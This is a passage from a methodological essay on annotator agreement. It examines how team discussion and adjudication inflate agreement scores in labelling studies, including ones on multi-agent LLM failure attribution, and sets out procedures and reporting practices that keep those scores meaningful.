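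The reviewers were not neutral either. Their own method does not depend on human labels, because it tests a suspected error by correcting it and running the system again. They had also compared the models' answers with the labels while looking for reasons for low accuracy. If those answers influenced which labels they called uncertain, that would partly explain the low accuracy on the uncertain cases.

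In another experiment, they added a summary of the guidelines to GPT-4o's instructions. If the guidelines contained the knowledge the experts used, the summary should have brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the labels. Accuracy rose from 20.7% to 23.6% on one part of the dataset and fell from 40.5% to 35.5% on the other, but neither change was large compared with the variation between runs. This is consistent with the experts relying on unwritten rules, but GPT-4o may simply have applied the written ones badly.

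Some cases also appear to have had no answer for the experts to find. Who&When's logs record what each agent produced but leave out the inputs it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases. Experts who discuss one of these cases can persuade one another, but they still lack the information needed to identify the cause reliably.

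### Failures labelled independently

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports labels from three hired experts who never had to agree. Each expert reviewed 289 logs alone and marked every step they judged to have contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it slightly less than half the time.

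Some of this disagreement must come from differences in thoroughness, since the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. But the researchers also describe real differences of opinion about strategy. If the system starts by writing code, an expert who thinks it should search the web first will see an error, while another will accept the choice. A team required to name one step would have had to settle such differences.

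The fact that earlier benchmarks accepted only a single answer can explain only part of why language models looked bad at this task, though the researchers conclude that it was the only reason. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the Who&When logs and kept the same labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 6.0% to 20.7% on one part and from 15.3% to 40.5% on the other. Before that, the model had often named steps that didn't exist.

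Independent annotators agreed better in Luan, Yu and colleagues' *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where they had detailed rules and had practised on shared examples. The three annotators labelled 536 failures. For each one, they marked which of four categories applied, chose a main one, and identified the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error.

| What they labelled | Kappa | Cases on which all three agreed |
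|---|---|---|
| Main category | 0.622 | 85.6% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.574 | 52.2% |
| Responsible step | not calculated | 73.9% |
| Everything together | not calculated | 39.2% |

A fourth annotator then read the logs and the three sets of labels and decided the final label. The final label matched none of the three annotators' complete labels in 18.7% of cases, including 23 in which the three had agreed. In 123 instances, the fourth annotator added a category that none of the others had chosen. Of these additions, 86 were for one category, repeated or stalled progress, on which the first three had a kappa of only 0.374. The additions may be corrections, or they may reflect one person's idea of when a retry counts as being stuck. Luan and colleagues published all the original labels, so other researchers can test whether results depend on the fourth annotator.

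Researchers can avoid the problem by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. The label is the step they changed, so it doesn't depend on annotators agreeing. But inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, and a run with one known error lacks the competing mistakes that make real failures hard to explain.

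### Agreement as a ceiling for models

A model can match annotators more often than they match one another, even when they don't discuss their labels. Researchers often assume it can't, and so treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model could reach. Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, each picks the correct one 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, but a model that is always right matches each of them on 80%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) made the general case with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

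It is easiest to wrongly conclude that a model outperforms human annotators when the reference labels come from adjudication. In the data of Luan and colleagues, two annotators gave the same complete label in 52% of cases on average, but an annotator matched the final label in 58%. A model that matched the final label in 55% of cases would therefore score above the agreement between annotators and still do worse than the average annotator.

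The figures in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) are easy to misread in this way. Two researchers developed categories for the ways coding assistants misunderstand developers, and the language model GPT-5.4 then labelled 16,118 of these misunderstandings.

| | The two humans agreed | GPT-5.4 matched the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom of the misunderstanding | 79% | 84% |
| Cause of the misunderstanding | 65% | 72% |

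The model may not label better than the humans, although the figures suggest it does. If the reference labels came from settling the two humans' disagreements, half in favour of each, each human would match those labels on 79 + 21/2 = 89.5% of symptoms and 82.5% of causes, well above the model's figures. That comparison would be unfair to the model, because the humans helped to make the labels. It would be fairer to score a new annotator against the same labels.

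Discussion can also set the ceiling too high. In the two-team model, model Y scores 80% against team A. A careful person who had the written guidelines but missed the team's meetings would score the same, because they too would get every clear item right and guess on the rest. Yet Y seems to fall well short of human performance when compared with the roughly 93% agreement between members of the same team.

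### Checking automatic judges

Few teams can read thousands of logs, so many use a language model as an automatic judge and check it against human labels, as in the refusal study. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, followed the usual steps. The researchers developed failure categories, resolved their disagreements until they shared a set of definitions, and calibrated a language model on those definitions. Human experts then independently labelled 50 cases with the same definitions and matched the model on 48.

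This is good evidence that the model applies the definitions as those experts do. If those experts had taken part in the earlier discussions, it would be much weaker evidence of how experts who hadn't would label the cases.

Written definitions don't always produce agreement among judges. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models judged the same answers using the same definitions of failure but still disagreed about the detailed causes. Either the definitions left cases open or some of the models misapplied them. The team that wrote the definitions could miss any such gaps in a validation.

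*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) claims less for such checks, calling the agreement between its human annotator and a language model auxiliary evidence. The rules were final before the main labelling began, and kappa was calculated before adjudication. Kappa was 0.72 on failures taken from publications and 0.81 on failures reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The paper also reports a separate check between humans on 150 of the GitHub failures.

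One team's definitions can also become a tool for a whole field. MAST is a 2025 catalogue of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. Its developers reported a kappa of 0.88 among three annotators who independently labelled 15 logs. But this labelling was part of the analysis that produced the categories, so newcomers given the finished definitions might agree less, as in the refusal study. Luan and colleagues derived their four categories from MAST, and other researchers use MAST's automatic judge unchanged.

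Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, have since automated the whole process. Their program, AdaMAST, drafts categories from a system's logs, and four language models then test them on five new logs at a time. The models look for errors independently, keep those that at least two models report, and assign categories. They may discuss the categories for up to two rounds, and they build a shared store of decision rules and examples. If kappa is below 0.75, or the categories cover too few of the failures, the program merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for at most five rounds.

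Chance can inflate the final kappa, as it can when human teams stop revising once their score is high enough. If the categories never improve but each round has a 30% chance of reaching the target by luck, the chance that at least one of five rounds reaches it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The shared store of rules also has the same role as a team's meetings, because a fifth model given only the categories would not have those rules.

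Cemri and colleagues accept that meeting their target shows only that the categories are used consistently, and they also checked the categories against outside labels. Four software engineers had labelled 117 logs for a benchmark called TRAIL, and AdaMAST had not used those labels. A panel of language models agreed with the engineers on the broad area of failure, with a kappa of 0.682 using AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 using TRAIL's own. Comparison with the engineers' labels is a much stronger test than agreement among the four models, although the researchers had to decide which AdaMAST categories matched which TRAIL categories.

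The categories also helped agents perform better, but this is only weak evidence that the categories are right. In one test, a program used them to pick the best of five attempts at a computer task. The success rate was 61.8% without selection, 73.0% with categories drawn from the same kind of task, and 74.2% with categories drawn from olympiad problems. The program could also rely on general features of the logs, so it did well even with categories made for a different kind of task.

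### When rankings survive a change of labels

Older evidence suggests that rankings of systems can be more stable than the labels used to produce them. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, had different people judge which documents were relevant to the same searches. Any two of them agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either considered relevant, but the search systems ranked in almost the same order whoever supplied the labels. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for the ImageNet image collection by following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The new test set had new pictures as well as new labels, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of labelling alone.

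The opening example explains how an order can survive while the scores change. Replace model Y with model Z, which gets 85% of the clear items right and has also learned team A's conventions. X scores 97 against team A and Z scores 91. Against team B, they score 77 and 71. Both lose 20 points, but their order and the gap between them stay the same. In general, for two models with accuracies c₁ and c₂ on clear items that follow the conventions at rates r₁ and r₂:

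gap against the team whose conventions they learned = (1 − b)(c₁ − c₂) + b(r₁ − r₂)

average gap against a separate team = (1 − b)(c₁ − c₂)

Rankings therefore hold if all the models have learned the conventions about equally well, or if their scores on clear items differ so much that the borderline items cannot reverse the order. The search systems that Voorhees compared had no earlier judgements for those searches to learn from, so none had an advantage in matching a particular person's habits. Rankings are less reliable if one developer trained a model on the annotators' other labels, or put their examples in its instructions, and a competitor did not.

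Recent evidence on agent failures is more limited. When In and colleagues used three language models to judge six models' explanations, their ranking of the six stayed much the same. This suggests that the choice of judge mattered little, but they used the same human labels each time, so they did not test whether different labels would change the ranking.

Their results also show that the order of the models can depend on how much weight a score gives to agreement among the experts. Each model ranked the steps it suspected, and the researchers compared its list with the experts' marks. One score covers the top five steps and gives much more credit for steps that all three experts marked. The other covers the full list and gives credit in proportion to the number of experts who marked each step. The table shows both scores for systems with hand-designed teams of agents.

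| Model | Score favouring consensus (rank) | Proportional score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 (1) | 0.571 (1) |
| o3-mini | 0.437 (2) | 0.444 (5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 (3) | 0.496 (4) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.425 (4) | 0.541 (3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 (5) | 0.553 (2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 (6) | 0.389 (6) |

The best and worst models rank the same in both versions, but o3-mini and GPT-5.1 swap second and fifth place. The versions differ in length as well as weighting, so consensus is not the only reason for the swap. Still, a team that discussed each log and kept only the steps everyone accepted would have made a similar choice and left no record from which to calculate the other ranking.

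Comparing one system before and after a change is often safer than relying on the rates themselves. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept MAST's definitions and judge instructions but used a different language model as the judge. After training, the share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%. If the judge was too strict to the same degree both times, the fall is still informative. The 67.8% figure is much less informative, because a judge that applied the definitions differently could report a very different share for the same conversations.

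## Procedures that keep agreement scores meaningful

A team can discuss its task and still measure reproducibility if the discussion ends before the measurement starts and the agreement score uses only labels from annotators who took no part in the discussion.

### An order of work

The team in the refusal study, whose guidelines left "a recognizable part" of a harmful request undefined, could have worked like this:

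1. Develop the guidelines on a sample set aside for that purpose. Annotators can talk about these items as much as they like, because none of them will count towards the agreement score. This prevents people from agreeing only because they remember what the team decided about an item. It uses up some items, and the sample may still lack a kind of borderline item that turns up later. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* therefore recommends choosing as many difficult items as possible for this stage.
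2. Write every decision into the guidelines, with an example. If the team decides that a few general remarks are not a recognisable part, another team needs to be able to read that. This keeps rules from staying private, but it takes time and makes the guidelines longer and harder to follow. Annotators also can't write down a habit they haven't noticed. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, reduce this risk by recording every meeting and having each member draft guidelines alone before the team merges the drafts. A rule that only one member wrote down may be one that the others follow without thinking.
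3. Freeze the guidelines, so that every label in the test comes from the same version. Annotators who meet an unforeseen case apply the existing rules as best they can and note the problem for the next version. The team has to put up with known defects until then, and freezing does nothing about defects that nobody has found.
4. Give the guidelines to fresh annotators, who label a new sample independently. They can also have any training that the team has documented, but nothing else. This keeps the team's implicit knowledge out of the score. The team has to recruit and pay more people, and must not answer their questions informally. Fresh annotators may still share assumptions they brought with them, as untrained strangers often do.
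5. Compute agreement before anyone compares labels. A score from after a discussion partly measures how well people persuade one another. This step costs little beyond labelling enough items for a precise figure, but even a high score doesn't show that the labels are valid.
6. Only then adjudicate. Adjudication keeps slips out of the reference labels, but it takes up skilled people's time, and they may invent conventions of their own, which the score from step 5 doesn't cover.

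For the fifth step, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends about 500 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.05 around a score of 0.8. The published datasets it examined that measured agreement on only part of their data used a median of 200 items, which widens the interval to about ±0.08 when there are two equally common labels. These intervals account only for chance in the choice of items, so a team also needs several fresh annotators to see how much scores depend on who does the labeling.

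The test can cost less than labelling everything twice. Suppose a team has 5,000 items. If three fresh annotators each label the same 500 items and the other 4,500 are labelled once, the team pays for 1,500 + 4,500 = 6,000 labels, compared with 10,000 for double labelling. However, double labelling reveals slips throughout the dataset.

If the score is too low, the team can revise the guidelines and test them again on new items. It then needs new annotators as well, because the previous ones have discussed their disagreements. The team should report every attempt, since repeated tests can eventually produce a high score by luck.

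### Reporting a low first score

In *Beyond the Keyword*, Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) reported a low agreement score that they could have left out. They collected 1,000 Arabic posts containing the word *qalaq* ("anxiety" or "worry") and sorted them by purpose. Five categories covered uses such as personal distress, political worry and jokes, and a sixth covered everything else. Two annotators working independently agreed on 51.1% of the posts, with a kappa of 0.378 (95% confidence interval 0.338 to 0.417).

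Two of the researchers then reviewed all 1,000 posts and agreed on a final label for each, but the study still reports 0.378 as its only agreement score for two independent annotators.

The first-round labels also helped locate one source of disagreement. The guidelines mentioned news reports under both the leftover category and political worry, and one annotator used the political label 229 times while the other used it 120 times. But merging the two categories raises kappa only to 0.403, so their overlap was far from the only difficulty.

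The reviewers also checked the 511 posts on which the annotators had agreed, and changed 120 of those labels (23.5%). In 57 cases, both annotators had chosen the leftover category for a post that belonged under political worry according to the rule on news reports. The sixth step should therefore include at least a sample of the items on which annotators agreed.

Finally, a new annotator labelled 200 posts using only the written guidelines. These labels matched the final ones on 60.5% of the posts, with a kappa of 0.517. Agreement was 75.5% on posts recorded as consensus and 43.6% on those recorded as adjudicated. Disputed posts are harder for everyone, and one annotator may be unusual, but these figures give little reason to think that another team would reach the same decisions on the disputed posts.

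### A second team or a second panel

A stronger check is to compare the labels of two whole teams. If the second team receives the first team's final guidelines, the comparison tests the guidelines. If it receives only the original task and holds its own discussions, the comparison tests whether discussion leads separate teams to the same rules. Either way, researchers should calculate agreement both within each team and between the teams, because much higher agreement within teams than between them suggests that each team has rules the other lacks.

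Lee and colleagues had pairs of researchers hold separate discussions. They gave every pair the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities of a chatbot's reply: how appropriate, informative and humanlike it was. The researchers in each pair independently rated 50 replies on a five-point scale, discussed their differences for up to half an hour, and rated the same replies again until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then repeated the process with new replies.

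Two pairs followed this procedure. On all three qualities, members of a pair agreed more with each other than with members of the other pair, as in the two-team model. The two pairs came closest to each other on appropriateness. Since they had never communicated, people may already share an idea of what that word means.

The gap probably overstates the effect of general rules, because the scores come from replies that each pair had already discussed. Agreement fell for both pairs when they moved to new replies, and none of four other pairs who rated new replies every time reached 0.7.

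A second team costs nearly as much as the first, though it can label a smaller sample. Comparing the two teams' labels can't reveal mistakes that both teams make.

When a second adjudication panel checks the first, as in the study of eye specialists, it must not see the first panel's decisions. Ideally it also starts from its own independent labels, because two panels that choose between the same pair of proposed labels are more likely to reach the same decisions.

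The researchers should report separately how often the panels match on disputed items. Suppose there are two equally common labels, annotators agree on 800 of 1,000 items, and both panels keep those 800 labels. If the panels match on the other 200 items only half the time, as they would by chance, they still give the same label to 900 items, for a kappa of 0.80. The overall kappa is high even though the panels' decisions on the disputed items are not reproducible.

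### Describing items before seeing the categories

Annotators who choose from a list may notice only what is on it. To check for this, a team can ask people to describe the items in their own words before they see the categories, since annotators can't forget the categories once they have seen them.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied this check to a catalogue of ways discussions among AI agents go wrong, such as agents agreeing too early. They had used language models to help build the catalogue from 3,211 failed discussions. Without seeing the catalogue, three annotators described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failures. The researchers then matched the descriptions to the catalogue and found a specific type for 93.4% of the errors and at least a broad category for 98.1%.

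This is good evidence that the catalogue omits few errors that people notice. It is weaker evidence that the categories are right, because the researchers did the matching themselves and some categories are very broad. One of them, failure to recover from or correct a mistake, applied to 94.9% of the failed discussions. Outsiders could instead match the descriptions to both this catalogue and a different one. If both covered the descriptions equally well, high coverage would be no reason to prefer either.

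The check takes longer than choosing labels, and it doesn't measure reproducibility, because two annotators may describe different errors in the same discussion and both errors may fit the catalogue. Pitre and colleagues therefore also had the annotators assign labels with the catalogue in view. For specific types, the labels that two annotators shared made up an average of 73% of all the labels either one chose. For broad categories, the average was 82%. This measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is high when one category applies to nearly everything.

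### What to publish

Readers can judge an agreement score only if they know how the annotators came to agree. A team should therefore publish:

- every version of the guidelines, with dates and a note of which items the annotators labelled under each version
- who the annotators were, how the team recruited them, whether they knew one another, and what the team had told them about the task and the aims of the research
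- when the annotators talked, which items they discussed, and which decisions went into the guidelines
- agreement before discussion, with a confidence interval, and any later score under a separate name
- each annotator's original labels, the final label, and how the team arrived at it

Other researchers can use the individual labels to calculate a different agreement score or test whether a result depends on the adjudicators. In the Arabic study, a language model matched 79.8% of the final labels, but it would have matched 73.1% if the reviewers had not changed any labels that both annotators had agreed on. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to release both annotators' labels for every post, with a record of how each final label relates to them.

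Publishing details about annotators can compromise their privacy, especially in a small group where a job title may identify someone. A team can still report, without naming anyone, whether the annotators had met and what they had discussed.

### How far practice falls short

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025.

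| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reported it |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Any measure of agreement | about 40% |
| Usable guidelines | 34.1% |
| How the team handled disagreements | about 24% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Not every gap is a fault, because agreement and adjudication don't apply to tasks with a single annotator. Teams may also have trained annotators without mentioning it. The figure for guidelines is particularly uncertain, because people who read the same papers agreed on it with an alpha of only 0.328. However, the researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human annotation", and papers that emphasise annotation probably describe it better than most.

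*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found similar gaps in 298 publications that introduced datasets made with human annotators. Of these, 22% mentioned a pilot study, 18% mentioned training and 52% reported agreement. Among the labelled datasets, 46% had no clear account of adjudication, and no publication gave a confidence interval for its agreement score. One person classified all the publications but checked them several times.

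Kunilovskaya and colleagues make three minimum recommendations:

- For every annotation task, papers should report how the researchers recruited annotators, how many there were in total and per item, how many items they labelled, their training, expertise, language proficiency and pay, how the researchers controlled quality, and where to find the guidelines.
- For subjective tasks, papers should add relevant details of the annotators' backgrounds, such as age or nationality.
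- Papers that use annotators to evaluate models should give much more detail than they do now, because they report less than papers that create datasets.

These recommendations would help, but a paper could follow them without reporting whether the annotators talked to one another while labelling. The survey had no category for this either. It counted calibration sessions as training and recorded discussion as a method of adjudication, a method papers reported for about 5% of tasks. It doesn't show how often annotators consulted one another informally.

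Asking authors to report more may not be enough. Reporting was already improving before a leading group of conferences introduced a checklist covering annotation in 2022, and it improved more slowly afterward. The survey can't show what would have happened without the checklist.

### When only a few experts exist

The fourth step is impossible if everyone qualified to label the data already belongs to the team. This problem may be growing. In the papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined, the share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 19.2% in 2018–2021 to 37.2% in 2022–2025, although readers often disagreed about who counted as an expert.

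Suppose a project has five experts who all know one another. Three could write the guidelines while the other two stay out of the discussions, and then all five could independently label the same new sample. That gives three pairs of writers, one pair of outsiders and six mixed pairs. If the pairs of writers agree much more than the other pairs do, the guidelines probably leave out something the writers learned in their meetings. But with only two outsiders, the gap could also come from one person's habits.

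If all five annotators have discussed the task, they can still relabel some items after several months, which measures stability but not reproducibility. Advanced students can also label items using the guidelines. If their labels match the experts', the guidelines convey most of what is needed. Otherwise, either the guidelines are incomplete or the students lack the necessary knowledge, and the labels alone won't show which.

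The team can then claim that these experts label consistently, and can report how closely they agreed when working alone and how much discussion came first. These results don't show that people outside the group would produce the same labels. The team could accurately describe the labels as "the judgement of five specialists who developed the rules together". Such labels may be the best available, and a model that reproduces them may be useful to anyone who trusts those specialists.
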